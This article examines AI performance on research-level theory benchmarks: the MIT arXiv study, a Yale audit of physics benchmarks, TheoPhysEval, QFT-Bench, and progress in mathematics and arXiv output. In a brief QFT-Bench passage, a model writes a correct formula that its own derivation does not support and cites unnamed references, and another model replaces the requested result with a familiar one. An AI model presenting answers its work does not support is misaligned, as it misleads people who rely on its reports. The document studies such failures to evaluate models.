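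A result can also become public long before its paper does. Vivalt searched for such cases and found results in seminar abstracts, a conference abstract, presentation slides and an earlier program report. The main analysis excluded any paper with a possible early disclosure. The models recalled some results from the excluded papers but did not report recalling any from the 39 that remained.

Theorists also give seminars and post slides, and economists often circulate working papers for years. The MIT team's rule about first versions excludes revised arXiv papers but still allows a paper that is new to arXiv and has been on its author's website since 2024. Manso didn't describe any search for earlier versions.

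An answer may also be in the older literature without the experts knowing. In October 2025, senior OpenAI staff announced on X that GPT-5 had solved several open problems from the large collection posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Mathematicians soon pointed out that GPT-5 had found existing solutions in old papers, and the staff deleted their posts, according to The Decoder's *2026 will be for science what 2025 was for software engineering*. Kevin Weil, the head of OpenAI's science team, who had also posted the claim, later argued that recovering forgotten answers is useful because it saves people from struggling with problems that have already been solved.

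A benchmark for reasoning needs to distinguish working out an answer from recalling it. No cutoff date can guarantee this, because if a paper from February 2026 unknowingly repeats a theorem from 1994, a model may already know the theorem.

Still, leaks would have to be very common to explain the MIT result. Suppose the answers to 10% of the papers had leaked and GPT-5.5 solved all of those problems. Its solve rate on the other 90% would be (35 − 10)/90, or about 28%. About 30% of the papers would have to have leaked for its solve rate on the rest to be as low as o3's estimated 7%.

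### Was the test fair to the older models?

The older models are even less likely to have been trained on the answers. A draft posted online in spring 2025 could be in the training text of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, but not the other four models. Leaks would therefore inflate the rise as well as the final score.

The older models also have a small handicap, since a new paper may build on work published after their training cutoff. GPT-5.5 was tested on papers from the six months after its cutoff, while o1 was tested on papers written more than two years after its own. On problems from late 2023, o1 might have scored a little above 2%.

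The handicap is probably small because most derivations rely on methods that are decades old, and the premises supply the definitions a model needs. It could matter more in a fast-moving field. GPT-5.5's gains may combine fresher knowledge with better reasoning, because OpenAI fully retrained the base model (The Next Web, *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5, its first fully retrained base model since GPT-4.5*).

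Comparing GPT-5 with GPT-5.1 would be a cleaner test because they have the same knowledge cutoff. If GPT-5.1 scored much higher, newer knowledge would probably not be the reason. However, neither score is public.

### Could the premises or the judge have been too generous?

A problem's premises can unintentionally reveal part of the result. For instance, a premise might limit the problem to one kind of solution, even though the original researchers needed months to discover that the other kinds don't matter.

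A model can also guess the right answer. Zhu, Tian and colleagues point out in *Probing the Critical Point (CritPt) of AI Reasoning* (2025) that physics results often take familiar values such as 0, 1/2 or π, whatever the details of the system. They designed their physics benchmark, CritPt, around answers that are hard to guess, such as numbers to several decimal places. The MIT team had to use whatever answer each paper contained, so it guards against guessing by having the judge read the derivation as well.

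That works only if the judge can recognize a bad derivation. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that could easily fool a judge. When a shell explodes in flight, the fragments' center of mass keeps following the original path. In four attempts at a problem about such a projectile, GPT-5.6 Sol, a later OpenAI model, applied this fact to the places where the fragments landed. But fragments can land at different times, so their landing places don't describe the system at any single moment. The principle is correct and the argument reads well, but the conclusion doesn't follow without another assumption.

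The MIT judge had a list of traps to help it find flaws, but it had to find any unlisted flaw unaided. Zhu and colleagues warn that AI judges can react to superficial features, such as an answer's format, and are especially unreliable on material beyond their own ability.

In a test at Carnegie Mellon University, the AI model GPT-6 Astra judged 135 research papers written by AI systems, and scientists agreed with its verdicts on scientific quality in about two-thirds of cases, Inc. Russia reported. The AI judge in the MIT study had an easier job because it had an answer key and was marking one solution rather than a whole paper.

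o1 scored only about 2%, which suggests that neither lenient grading nor leaked answers inflated the scores much. If the judge had passed 10% of wrong solutions, o1 would have scored at least 10%. The premises also can't have given away many answers outright, or o1 would have solved more of the problems.

This argument is weaker for GPT-5.5, because its wrong solutions are probably more convincing than o1's, and a subtle hint may help only a model good enough to use it. If the judge passed 10% of GPT-5.5's wrong solutions, the true solve rate would be about 28%, the same as if 10% of the answers had leaked.

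### What physicists found when they rechecked wrong answers

The best evidence that benchmark scores can be too low comes from Ansari and colleagues, a Yale-led team that audited six widely used physics benchmarks. Leading models had scored surprisingly badly on these benchmarks, given how useful physicists found the models in practice.

For four of the benchmarks, the team ran GPT-5.6 Sol on 502 questions. The original graders accepted its answers to 252 and rejected the other 250. Doctoral students in physics then reviewed every rejected case and put each into one of three categories:

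| Benchmark | Rejected answers | Model's error | Correct answer marked wrong | Faulty question or answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Physics | 98 | 8 | 4 | 86 |
| PHYBench | 56 | 3 | 40 | 13 |
| PRISM-Physics | 74 | 0 | 48 | 26 |
| UGPhysics | 22 | 1 | 3 | 18 |
| All four | 250 | 12 | 95 | 143 |

Only 12 of the 250 rejections, about 5%, were clear errors by the model on a sound question.

Some faults are in the grading, and others are in the questions or answer keys. One PHYBench problem is to find the tension in a rope around three balls of weight *P*. GPT-5.6 Sol answered *P*/(3√6) and got no credit because the key gave √6*P*/18, although the two expressions are equal. A PRISM-Physics question requires the time an electron takes to reach a detector, but provides no distance, speed or other data from which to work it out. The answer key for an HLE-Physics question has an arithmetic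 mistake in its last step, so it gives −√2 for a ratio that can't be negative. The correct value is 2 − √2.

The model may have made many more than 12 mistakes, though, because the reviewers recorded a benchmark error whenever a question was faulty, even if the model's answer was also bad.

The reviewers also disagreed fairly often. Two people reviewed 196 of the cases, and they chose different categories in 56, which a third review settled. In 34 of those 56, they disagreed only about whether to blame the question or the grader. In the other 22, one reviewer blamed the model and the other didn't. All the reviewers saw a preliminary review written by AI, which may have influenced them.

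Nobody reviewed the 252 accepted answers, which is a more serious limitation for judging the net error. The audit could find correct answers that the graders had rejected but not wrong answers that they had accepted, so correcting the errors it found could only raise the scores.

The way the team chose which questions to keep may also have inflated the corrected scores. On HLE-Physics, GPT-5.6 Sol's average over four attempts rose from 47% on 202 questions to 79% on the 116 that the team kept. But the original grader had already accepted an answer from the same model on 104 of those 116. Removing faulty questions only from those where the grader had rejected the model's answers would raise the score, even if just as many of the accepted questions were faulty.

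### Why did the CritPt score rise from 32% to 94%?

CritPt produced the most striking numbers in the audit. More than 50 physicists wrote its problems, which were new, unpublished and based on their own research, at about the level of a first exercise for a new graduate student. Seventy of the 71 main problems form the test, and the other is a public example. In September 2025, Zhu and colleagues reported that GPT-5 solved 4.0% of the test problems, or 11.7% when it could run code and search the web.

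By 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 32.3% in tests by the company Artificial Analysis. Ansari and colleagues then obtained much higher scores with the same model:

| Problems | Measure | Score |
|---|---|---|
| All 70, original wording | average of five attempts | 32.3% |
| 56 reviewed, original wording | average of four attempts | 82.6% |
| 54 kept after repairs | average of four attempts | 87.5% |
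| 54 kept after repairs | solved at least once in four attempts | 94.4% |

The team had experts for 56 of the 70 problems, found faults in 21 of those, repaired 19 and dropped two. The 94.4% score covers only the remaining 54 problems, so the corrections alone don't explain the rise from 32%.

The 94.4% is also a pass@4 score, which counts a problem as solved if any of four attempts succeeds, while the 32.3% is an average over single attempts. A model with a 50% chance of solving each problem on each try would average 50% but score 94% on pass@4, because it would fail all four tries only one time in 16.

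The rise from 32.3% to 82.6% is a better comparison, because both figures are averages and the wording of the problems is the same. The 14 problems the team didn't review can't explain the rise, since GPT-5.6 Sol would still have scored 66% on the full 70 even if it had failed all 14.

Most of the gap must therefore come from how the answers were obtained and marked. CritPt's official answers are private, so the Yale team's experts worked out their own, with one reviewer for each problem. The official key may contain errors, or its automatic grader may reject correct answers. The models in the audit could also use tools, which had nearly tripled GPT-5's score in 2025, so a difference in tool access might explain part of the gap. Reviewers could use AI too, so they could have missed a mistake that their AI shared with the tested model, though the team required them to verify their results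 independently.

A separate audit supports the general finding. Ansari and colleagues note that Anthropic had experts correct 31 of CritPt's problem statements, and its model Fable 5.1 then averaged 88.4% over 16 attempts. That is close to 87.5%, but the audit used a different model, questions and judge, so the match may be partly luck.

### Would the MIT benchmark have the same faults?

The MIT study probably avoids one of these problems, graders that reject correct answers because they apply fixed rules. The Yale-led audit found 95 correct answers that had been marked wrong, 88 of them on PHYBench and PRISM-Physics, whose graders apply such rules to the final answer. AI judges helped grade the other two benchmarks and rarely rejected a correct answer. The MIT judge is also an AI model, and its instructions allow for alternative routes to a solution. It could still reject a sound derivation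 because it misjudges an unfamiliar step, which can't happen on a benchmark that grades only final answers.

Faulty questions are a bigger concern. In one CritPt problem, the solver must find the energy of a well-known magnetic model but isn't told which of two common conventions to use. The two give energies that differ by a factor of four. Physicists wrote that problem, and it passed several rounds of expert review. Manso mentioned no human check of the MIT packages.

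The MIT answer keys come from research papers, which authors usually check more carefully than exam questions. But experts also make mistakes in their own derivations. Sky News Arabia's *هل يحقق الذكاء الاصطناعي اختراقا في الفيزياء؟* reported that an OpenAI model's answers to a set of unpublished physics problems exposed some of these mistakes.

Two results from the audit give a rough idea of how much such faults might lower a score. On CritPt, the model scored 82.6% before the repairs and 87.5% after them, graded against experts' answers both times. Unclear wording had lowered its score by only about 6%, so it must often have inferred the intended meaning correctly. The team also found faults, including wrong answer keys, in 30 of the 50 problems in CMT-Benchmark, which covers the theory of solids and other condensed matter. They repaired 29 and dropped one. With the same grader throughout,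 GPT-5.6 Sol's average rose from 61.0% to 87.2%, so the faults had lowered its score by about 30%.

If faults lowered GPT-5.5's score on the MIT problems by a similar proportion, its solve rate on sound questions would be between 37% and 50%. The faults would probably have lowered the older models' scores too. If they lowered every score by 30%, correcting for them would change the rise from 2% to 35% into one from about 3% to 50%. The ratio would stay the same, but the gain in percentage points would be larger.

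### Which way does the net error probably run?

The errors could easily cancel out. Suppose that 5% of the answers had leaked, that the judge passed 5% of wrong solutions, and that 20% of the packages had faults that kept any correct solution from matching the key. GPT-5.5's true solve rate on sound questions whose answers hadn't leaked would then be 35%, the same rate the researchers measured.

The 20% is in line with the losses on CritPt and CMT-Benchmark. The two 5% figures are deliberately pessimistic, since there is no direct evidence of leaks in the MIT set and o1's score suggests that the judge was fairly strict. So 35% is more likely to be too low than too high. But this conclusion is weak without a check of the MIT problems, and an error of a few points in either direction wouldn't be surprising.

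Several checks would settle much of it:

- **Expert marking.** Physicists, economists and statisticians could mark a sample of GPT-5.5's solutions without seeing the judge's verdicts. The sample should include accepted solutions as well as rejected ones. Marking all 260 would be about as much work as the Yale-led team's review of 250.
- **Scores by month.** GPT-5.5 can't have trained on papers that appeared after its release, so a much lower solve rate in May 2026 than in December 2025 would suggest leaks. With about 43 papers a month, the margin of error would be around 14 percentage points for each month, so only a large effect would show.
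- **A search for earlier versions.** The researchers could look for drafts, slides and abstracts, as Vivalt did, and ask the models whether they remember each result.
- **Different premises.** Experts could rewrite some packages, adding missing assumptions and removing possible hints. If the solve rate changed a lot, the original score would depend heavily on how the screener had worded the problems.

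## How do newer models do on similar tests?

GPT-5.5, the newest model in the study, was about six months old when the press reported the 35% figure in early October 2026. By then, OpenAI had released its GPT-5.6 models in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports a score of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems.

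So the best models could almost certainly solve more than 35% of the problems by the time anyone read the study, but it's harder to say how many more. Suppose the rise from the o1 preview to GPT-5.5 continued for the five months between GPT-5.5 and Astra. Astra would then solve 44% of the MIT problems if the solve rate kept gaining the same number of percentage points each month, 56% if the odds of solving a problem kept growing by the same percentage each month, and 74% if the solve rate kept growing by the same percentage each month.

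No rerun of the MIT problems on later models appears to be public, so the evidence has to come from other tests.

### Fifty unpublished physics problems

The most important of these tests is Suvrat Raju's physics benchmark. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) describes the finished version, which has 50 unpublished problems in areas from fluid flow to string theory. A typical problem would take an expert in the right specialty a day, and experts in neighboring specialties considerably longer. GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50.

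Contributors had to supply a problem related to current research, with a known answer that was easy to check, hard to guess and not publicly available. Some took results from their research notes. More often, they changed a calculation from one of their recent papers so that the old answer wouldn't help anyone guess the new one. The organizers asked for the hardest problems people could come up with, but kept problems that AI could already solve because they wanted the set to represent ordinary research.

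One problem is based on a paper Raju co-wrote about black strings, which are stretched-out relatives of black holes. The paper's calculations were for a five-dimensional spacetime, and the problem is to find a similar result in four dimensions. A solver has to find the paper, rework its equations for four dimensions and write a program to solve them numerically, taking care at the end points, where the equations are hard to handle numerically. Raju took about a day to solve it, even starting from the original calculations.

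Chandra and colleagues call this "turn-the-crank" research, which uses known techniques to extend a known result. The set contains no important open questions, because the organizers advised contributors to publish those instead.

Every answer is a number or a short list of numbers. When the natural answer was a formula, the organizers gave values for the quantities in it and asked for the result. They also gave values for irrelevant quantities, presumably to avoid giving away which ones mattered. Numeric answers let them grade without an AI judge, which they considered an unnecessary source of error.

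Each model ran inside a program, such as OpenAI's Codex or Anthropic's Claude Code, that let it write and run code. It got one attempt at each problem, no hints, and up to eight hours for most problems. The organizers ran the whole set twice, once with web search and once without:

| Model | Solved with web search | Solved without | Cost per problem with web search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 | $2.33 |
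| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 | $4.81 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 | $1.90 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 27 | 25 | $0.75 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 | about $1.80, on a subscription |

Small gaps in this table could easily be due to chance. With web search, Astra solved three problems that Opus missed, and Opus solved none that Astra missed. If the two were equally good, all three disagreements would favor the same model about one time in four. Chance can't explain the gap from 35%, though, because the 95% Wilson interval for a score of 49 out of 50 is about 90% to nearly 100%.

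### What difference did web search make?

Internet access helped the models very little, which surprised the organizers. Many of the problems depend on detailed formulas from the literature, and in one case a person couldn't even understand the notation without looking up an earlier paper. The models still solved most of these problems offline. Chandra and colleagues conclude that leading models have memorized large parts of the physics literature.

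Without web access, Astra failed three problems that it had solved with it, two of them because it wrongly decided they were impossible. Searching sometimes hurt Opus's answers. On a problem about particles in a swirling fluid, it used the starting conditions from a related paper instead of those in the question, a mistake it didn't make offline. Gemini and GLM made a similar mistake on the black string problem, using the paper's five-dimensional formulas unchanged. GLM scored better offline largely because an early sign error in its online run spoiled the later answers in a linked set of problems about electrons in materials.

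The MIT researchers also blocked internet access, and these results suggest that doing so did little to lower their models' scores. That inference is safer for GPT-5.5 than for o1, because o1 may have memorized less.

### When the experts were wrong

Astra's first score on the full set was nearly 90%. The last few points came from correcting the answer key.

As Kagan-Kans reported in Understanding AI, the team gave Astra the human solutions to the problems it had missed and asked it to find its mistakes. Astra replied that the mistakes were in the human solutions. The contributors rechecked their work, found and corrected subtle errors, and Astra's answers turned out to be right. Its score rose from nearly 90% to 98%, a difference of about five problems, so roughly one in ten of the original answers, which specialists had written for the test, must have been faulty.

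Andreas Karch, a physicist at the University of Texas at Austin, wrote one of the faulty answers. He now gives Astra one of his old papers every day to check for errors, and it comments on nearly all of them. The comments may be trivial, but they still give some reason to doubt the MIT answer keys, which come straight from papers.

The corrected score of 98% could be slightly too high. The experts rechecked the answers that Astra disputed, so they could have missed a mistake that Astra shared with the answer key, and some contributors had used AI to solve their own problems. After the final runs, the team also found that two questions hadn't fully specified their conventions, and it accepted the ones the models had chosen.

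The only question Astra still failed was to find a differential equation with at most five terms that produces a given plotted curve. No model solved it. The intended solution involves some wordplay, and Kagan-Kans describes the problem as something of a trick question.

Raju doesn't plan a second version. "We've kind of hit the ceiling of well-defined calculations that people can do," he told Kagan-Kans. Contributors had already submitted the hardest problems they could. Harder ones exist in open research, but nobody knows the answers, so they can't be used in this kind of test. The set is still useful for testing weaker models, since DeepSeek and GLM solved only about half of it.

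### Quantum field theory

Another test with very high scores, from October 2026, covers only quantum field theory, the mathematical framework behind particle physics. *LLMs Can Tackle High Energy Theoretical Physics, yet Gaps Remain* introduces QFT-Bench, a set of 75 problems that range from hard graduate exercises to easy research. The researchers wrote some of the problems themselves and adapted others from course materials and textbooks, adding assumptions the originals left out. They also gave early versions of the problems to Claude Sonnet 5 and used its responses to find ambiguous wording.

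Each answer is a closed-form result, usually a formula. A computer algebra program checks whether it equals the reference answer, and if the program can't confirm this, Claude Opus 5 judges whether they match. The AI judge has a large effect on scores. The program confirmed 68% of GPT-6.1 Sol's answers, and the judge accepted the rest, raising the score to 100%. In a sample of 60 responses, human experts agreed with the judge about correctness 98% of the time.

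Twelve of the 39 models scored above 95%. This sounds like a dramatic advance on the MIT result until one looks at the older models:

| OpenAI model | Release | QFT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 57% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 92% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 99% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | September 2026 | 100% |

GPT-4o, which is older than any model in the MIT study, could already solve more than half of these problems. QFT-Bench is clearly much easier than the MIT test, and a score near 100% on it is weak evidence of how well the same model would do on new papers.

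Conceptual errors made up 23% of failures among the stronger half of the models and 47% among the weaker half. The largest group of failures, at 32%, came from not following instructions, such as giving the right formula without putting it in the box that the grader looked for.

Another 23% came from replacing the requested result with a more familiar one. One problem specified an unusual normalization for an electric charge. The Chinese model Kimi K3 derived the correct expression, then multiplied it by a constant to match the usual textbook form. The MIT team's list of traps is meant to catch a similar tendency.

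The researchers also looked for correct answers that the model's own working doesn't support. In one case, Opus 4.6 had to derive a theory's central charge, a number that here depends on a parameter λ. Its last displayed expression simplifies to a constant that would make the central charge 2 for every λ. The model then wrote the correct λ-dependent formula anyway, mentioning "careful sign tracking" and unnamed references. On average, 7.2% of a model's correct answers had this flaw, though the strongest models had almost none.

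That 7.2% is uncertain, however, because the experts agreed with the AI judge in only 73% of cases on whether the working supported the answer. If AI judges are this much worse at following an argument than at comparing formulas, the MIT scores could contain more grading errors than scores based on final answers alone. The MIT judge's list of steps and traps may reduce those errors.

### Two older benchmarks

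*Theoretical physics benchmark (TPBench)* (Chung, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tested models of o1's generation on 57 problems at five levels of difficulty. The 11 at the highest level are research problems, each comparable to one nontrivial step in a published paper. Models write their final answers as computer code so that the answers can be checked automatically.

GPT-4o solved almost nothing beyond undergraduate level. The o1 preview solved many of the easier graduate problems but rarely a harder one. The o3-mini models, from January 2025, solved about half of the advanced graduate problems and a few of the research ones. The published scores don't cover later models. These results fit well with o1's score of about 2% on the MIT problems.

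This result is hard to reconcile with GPT-4o's 57% on QFT-Bench, which supposedly starts at the level of hard graduate exercises. Either QFT-Bench is easier than its label suggests, or its problems are closer to material the models had memorized. Either way, the labels "graduate" and "research level" are poor guides for comparing benchmarks.

FrontierScience, OpenAI's benchmark of expert-written questions, has a research set of 60 tasks in physics, chemistry and biology. Each task is marked out of 10, with some points for intermediate steps, and a model needs at least 7 to pass. In OpenAI's *Evaluating AI's ability to perform scientific research tasks* (2025), GPT-5.2 passed 25% of the tasks, the best result at the time. It scored 77% on the benchmark's olympiad questions, which have short answers.

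The latest score found on the research set is 33.4%, for ByteDance's Seed-2.0-Pro in May 2026. It comes from Wizwand's leaderboard, *Scientific research reasoning on FrontierScience Research*, which is less trustworthy than OpenAI's figures, although its 25.2% for GPT-5.2 agrees with them. OpenAI also discarded some tasks that its internal models got right, which probably makes the set harder for its models than for competitors' models.

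### The tests side by side

| Test | Source of problems | Field | Form of answer | Tools | Newest model with a score | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT study | new arXiv papers | seven fields, including economics and physics | full solution, judged with its reasoning | 22 checking tools, no web | GPT-5.5 | about 35% |
| TheoPhysEval | experts' unpublished results | theoretical physics | numbers | code, with or without web | GPT-6 Astra | 98% with web, 92% without |
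| QFT-Bench | original problems and adapted course material | quantum field theory | formula | none mentioned | GPT-6.1 Sol | 100% |
| TPBench, research level | mostly new problems | cosmology and high-energy physics | formula written as code | none in the main test | o3-mini | a few of 11 |
| FrontierScience, research set | expert-written tasks | physics, chemistry and biology | written solution, 7 of 10 points to pass | none mentioned | Seed-2.0-Pro | 33% |

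About half of the TheoPhysEval problems are in high-energy physics, gravitation or cosmology, which the MIT study also covers. None of the other tests includes economics or has a section on statistics as its own field, so they don't test those parts of the MIT result.

### Why 35% on one test and 98% on another?

The newer model may not account for the whole difference, because the same model can get very different scores on different tests. *TCSAlgBench* (2026) lists two scores for GPT-5.5, the model behind the MIT figure: 84% on the June 2026 edition of ArXivMath and 18% on its own test of proofs in theoretical computer science.

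Like the MIT benchmark, ArXivMath uses recent arXiv papers. According to *Beyond Benchmarks*, its questions come only from abstracts, so that they concern a paper's central results. But the model only has to return a final answer, such as a number or a formula. TCSAlgBench requires a proof, and GPT-5.5 scored 18% on it even with five runs and 10 rounds of discussion between a prover and a verifier. The MIT study requires the right result and sound reasoning, and both its requirements and its score fall between those of the other two benchmarks.

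The three tests cover different subjects, so the form of the answer may not explain all of the difference in scores. GPT-5.5's scores on ArXivMath and TCSAlgBench differ by 66 points, slightly more than the 63 points between the MIT result and Astra's 98%. A gap that large could therefore come from differences between tests, even if the models had not improved.

Newer models show the same pattern, scoring high on TheoPhysEval but much lower on research problems. Opus 5.5 solved 92% of TheoPhysEval but passed only 46 of 168 runs (27%) on the complete research tasks in *FrontierPhysics* (2026). Astra scored 98% on TheoPhysEval but only 14% on the unresolved problems in OpenProblemBench.

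**Originality.** The black-string problem shows why TheoPhysEval could be easier than the MIT test despite its difficult calculations. An MIT question would ask for the original paper's result before any model had been trained on it, whereas TheoPhysEval asks for a variation years later, when the method is in the literature and models have probably learned it. Chandra and colleagues do think that their problems are, on average, more advanced than those in other physics collections, including CritPt, but they base this on reading through the problems.

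An MIT answer key can contain several results, and a model must get all of them right to solve the problem. In *PHYRD* (2026), a benchmark of multi-part theoretical physics problems, GPT-5.6 Sol answered eight of nine parts of one problem and four of five parts of another. Under that rule, neither problem would count as solved. Most TheoPhysEval problems have a single final answer.

**Time and attempts.** An MIT attempt took about 20 minutes, while TheoPhysEval allowed hours. More time and more attempts can greatly improve results, as *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) shows with 100 research-level mathematics questions. After one attempt by each of the first group of models, 41 questions remained unsolved. Twenty runs each with three of those models reduced this to 16, and three runs with two models that think for longer reduced it to 2. Most of the improvement therefore came before the next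 generation of models, which solved just one more question in September 2026. These counts combine the successes of several models, so no single model did as well.

TheoPhysEval found errors in about a tenth of its own answer keys. A similar error rate in the MIT keys would explain only about 4 points of the gap.

Models on TheoPhysEval could write and run their own programs, which is essential for a problem like the black string that has no exact solution on paper. Manso described tools for checking steps but didn't say whether the models could run other code. Problems that need heavy numerical work would be much harder without running code, though the MIT screener probably excluded many of them when it removed papers based on simulations.

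The best evidence for real progress since GPT-5.5 is that scores on TheoPhysEval rose from about 60% to nearly 90% within a few weeks, before anyone corrected the answers. The comparison is rough, because the 60% was a preliminary result and Raju doesn't name the models behind it. But a slightly different set of problems is unlikely to explain a gain of nearly 30 points.

### How to separate the causes

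Running GPT-5.5 on TheoPhysEval would help most for the least effort. The problems are available for download, and Astra's run with web search cost only $116. GPT-5.5 should take the test without web access, because it could otherwise find material about the problems that is now public. A score near Astra's 92% would mean the MIT problems are much harder or their grading is much stricter. A score of 50% would mean newer models have improved a lot.

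Astra's training text may include some of the papers used for the MIT problems, so the MIT team would need a fresh sample to test it. The team would also have to run GPT-5.5 on that sample, in case the new papers were easier or harder than the old ones. Running both models on 260 papers would cost about $2,600, using Manso's figure of roughly $5 per attempt.

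## Will other theoretical fields follow mathematics?

The MIT researchers think AI's impact on mathematics could extend to other areas of research, according to La Nación's *Crece la capacidad de la IA para resolver problemas científicos*. Of the seven fields they studied, probability is the closest to mathematics because it is a branch of it, and theoretical statistics is nearly as close. Theorists in physics and economics also spend much of their time on mathematics, and AI can probably do most of that work. But a correct derivation settles less in those fields than in mathematics.

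### What happened in mathematics

The First Proof project tests AI on unpublished research problems, and expert mathematicians grade the answers. The best performers solved a few of the ten problems in February 2026, six or seven in June and nine in October, according to the Hindustan Times' *As AI cracks hard Math, how will my son's generation thrive?*. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) puts the February figure at over half, but says the models had "varying levels of autonomy", so people probably helped with some of those solutions.

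With only ten problems, the 95% Wilson interval for nine correct is wide, roughly 60% to 98%. But the problems are difficult. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) reports that at least a couple of the February ones had been open for years before their authors solved them.

On October 6, OpenAI announced that its agents had used an unreleased model to solve at least 372 long-standing problems in a matter of weeks. The average solution took about as much computing as three hours of reasoning with OpenAI's public models, according to the Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026). OpenAI published the results in 722 papers, and by mid-October it had withdrawn three and revised 14.

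OpenAI gave its agents 4,000 problems, and they solved about 9% of them. That is far below the 90% on First Proof, but every First Proof problem had already been solved by somebody, while nobody knew whether the 4,000 could be solved yet. OpenAI hasn't said which problems its agents failed to solve. A full list would show whether some kinds of mathematics are much harder for AI than others. A poor record on problems that come from physics, for example, would suggest that AI will also struggle with the physicists' own questions.

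### Why other fields might follow

A derivation can be completed without a laboratory, but if an AI model proposes a new alloy, somebody has to make and test it, which may take months. Much of theoretical physics and economics also consists of ordinary mathematical tasks, such as solving differential equations or finding where a function is largest, so a model that gets better at mathematics should get better at these too.

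Wei, a researcher at OpenAI, told Scientific American that the company wanted methods that also work outside mathematics. It tested them on mathematics partly because people can agree on whether a proof is correct.

That agreement also helps with training. In *What is the best path forward for AI in academia?* (Koperniak, 2026), Sasha Rakhlin, who directs MIT's Statistics and Data Science Center, discusses his 2026 essay on how AI is changing academia. Rakhlin thinks the pace of AI progress in a discipline depends heavily on how quickly and reliably people or programs can check the results. With a fast, reliable check, a model can make many attempts and learn from the ones that pass.

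Proof assistants, programs that verify a proof line by line, give mathematicians an unusually good way to check their results. The best known is Lean, which Leonardo de Moura developed at Microsoft Research in 2013, according to The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask*.

To have the program Lean check a proof that the sum of two even numbers is even, a mathematician must first define an even number as one that equals 2*k* for some whole number *k*. In the proof, the two numbers are 2*a* and 2*b*, and their sum is 2(*a* + *b*), which fits the definition. Lean checks that each step follows from the definitions and from results it has already accepted, and it rejects the proof if any step doesn't. The check is the same whether a person or a model wrote the proof.

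People still have to check that the formal statement means what they intended. In September 2026, OpenAI's agents solved a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, about whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. Researchers later found places where the proof and its computer-checked version didn't fully match, though they didn't show that the result was wrong.

Physicists have only begun to write their work in a form that computers can check, as The News International noted, but this difference from mathematics may matter less than it first appears. Only 127 of OpenAI's 372 solved problems, about a third, came with a computer-checked proof, and First Proof relies on human graders. Models also got much better at physics calculations without formal proofs, as their scores on TheoPhysEval show. Developers can train models on these calculations too, because a number or a formula is easy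 to check against a known answer. The lack of formal proofs in other fields probably does more to make AI's findings hard to trust than to stop AI from making them.

In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) of Purdue University tried the mathematicians' approach on other subjects. They gave groups of agents a topic, access to the literature and some computing tools, but no scientific ideas, and told them to make useful progress and not stop. Within weeks, the agents had written research notes, formal proofs and draft papers in five areas of optimization theory and physical science, including thermodynamics and catalysis.

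The two researchers found no major scientific error in the part they checked, but they estimate that a full review would take them months, and they don't yet know how much of the work is new. None of the five areas is among the MIT team's seven fields. The experiment makes it more plausible that AI can do routine theory outside mathematics, but it doesn't show how often AI succeeds.

### Are theorists already publishing more?

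If AI helps theorists more than experimenters, theorists' output should have grown faster since the models improved. Contaldi (2026), a physicist at Imperial College London, looked for this difference in the number of new papers on arXiv. He used only dates, subject categories and lists of authors, and did not try to detect text written by AI.

High-energy physics is a good place to look because its theorists and experimenters share conferences, funding and publishing habits. In theory, annual growth rose from 4.3% in 2025 to 21.6% in 2026. In experiment, it fell from 13.8% to 10.6%. The table compares January to September of each year with the same months of the year before, and leaves out papers that are also listed under computer science:

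| Field | Growth in 2025 | Growth in 2026 | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 6.1% | 43.6% | +37.5 |
| Statistics | 15.1% | 38.3% | +23.2 |
| Quantum physics | 13.3% | 33.6% | +20.3 |
| High-energy theory | 4.3% | 21.6% | +17.3 |
| Economics and quantitative finance | 22.5% | 33.9% | +11.4 |
| General relativity and quantum cosmology | 8.8% | 19.5% | +10.7 |
| High-energy experiment | 13.8% | 10.6% | −3.2 |

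Understanding AI, which counted through October, puts growth in high-energy theory even higher, at about 30%. The biggest annual increase in the previous two decades was 8%.

The fields that sped up most are those whose research consists mainly of formal reasoning and writing, not those whose researchers took up AI agents fastest. In the one survey Contaldi found, economists and social scientists were the most likely to use a popular coding agent and mathematicians the least. This suggests that a field's speedup depends on whether the tools can do its main work.

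The pattern is less clear on another of Contaldi's measures, which compares each field with its own earlier trend. High-energy theory and high-energy experiment were both about 15% above trend, though the figure for experiment is less reliable because its trend is noisy. Growth in high-energy theory picked up around December 2025, just after companies released models that could work alone for long periods. But growth in economics and statistics began to pick up between late 2024 and mid-2025, so those models can't have started it.

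More papers don't necessarily mean more solved problems. An author can split one result into three papers, or publish a small variation that once wouldn't have been worth a week's work. AI can also help authors write up results they already had more quickly. arXiv cited an increase in thin, fragmented and machine-written papers when it limited each submitter to two new papers a month from October 1.

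AI can now greatly reduce the time it takes to produce a paper. For Contaldi's own paper, Claude Opus 5.5 collected the data, ran the analysis and wrote the first draft in under four hours. Contaldi estimates that this work would otherwise have taken at least a working week.

Nobody has had time to read all the extra physics papers, and opinions differ on their value. Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist at Columbia University, wrote in *Some HEP-TH News* that he hadn't heard of many significant new results among them. Matthew Schwartz, a Harvard physicist who uses AI agents heavily, told Understanding AI that many were "poorly written" but that the science was probably solid.

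### Probability and statistics

A theorem in probability, such as one about random walks, is true or false in the same way as a theorem in algebra, and mathematicians can check its proof in Lean. OpenAI's October release included probability problems, but there are no separate numbers for the field because OpenAI hasn't said how many its agents attempted and Contaldi counts probability as part of mathematics.

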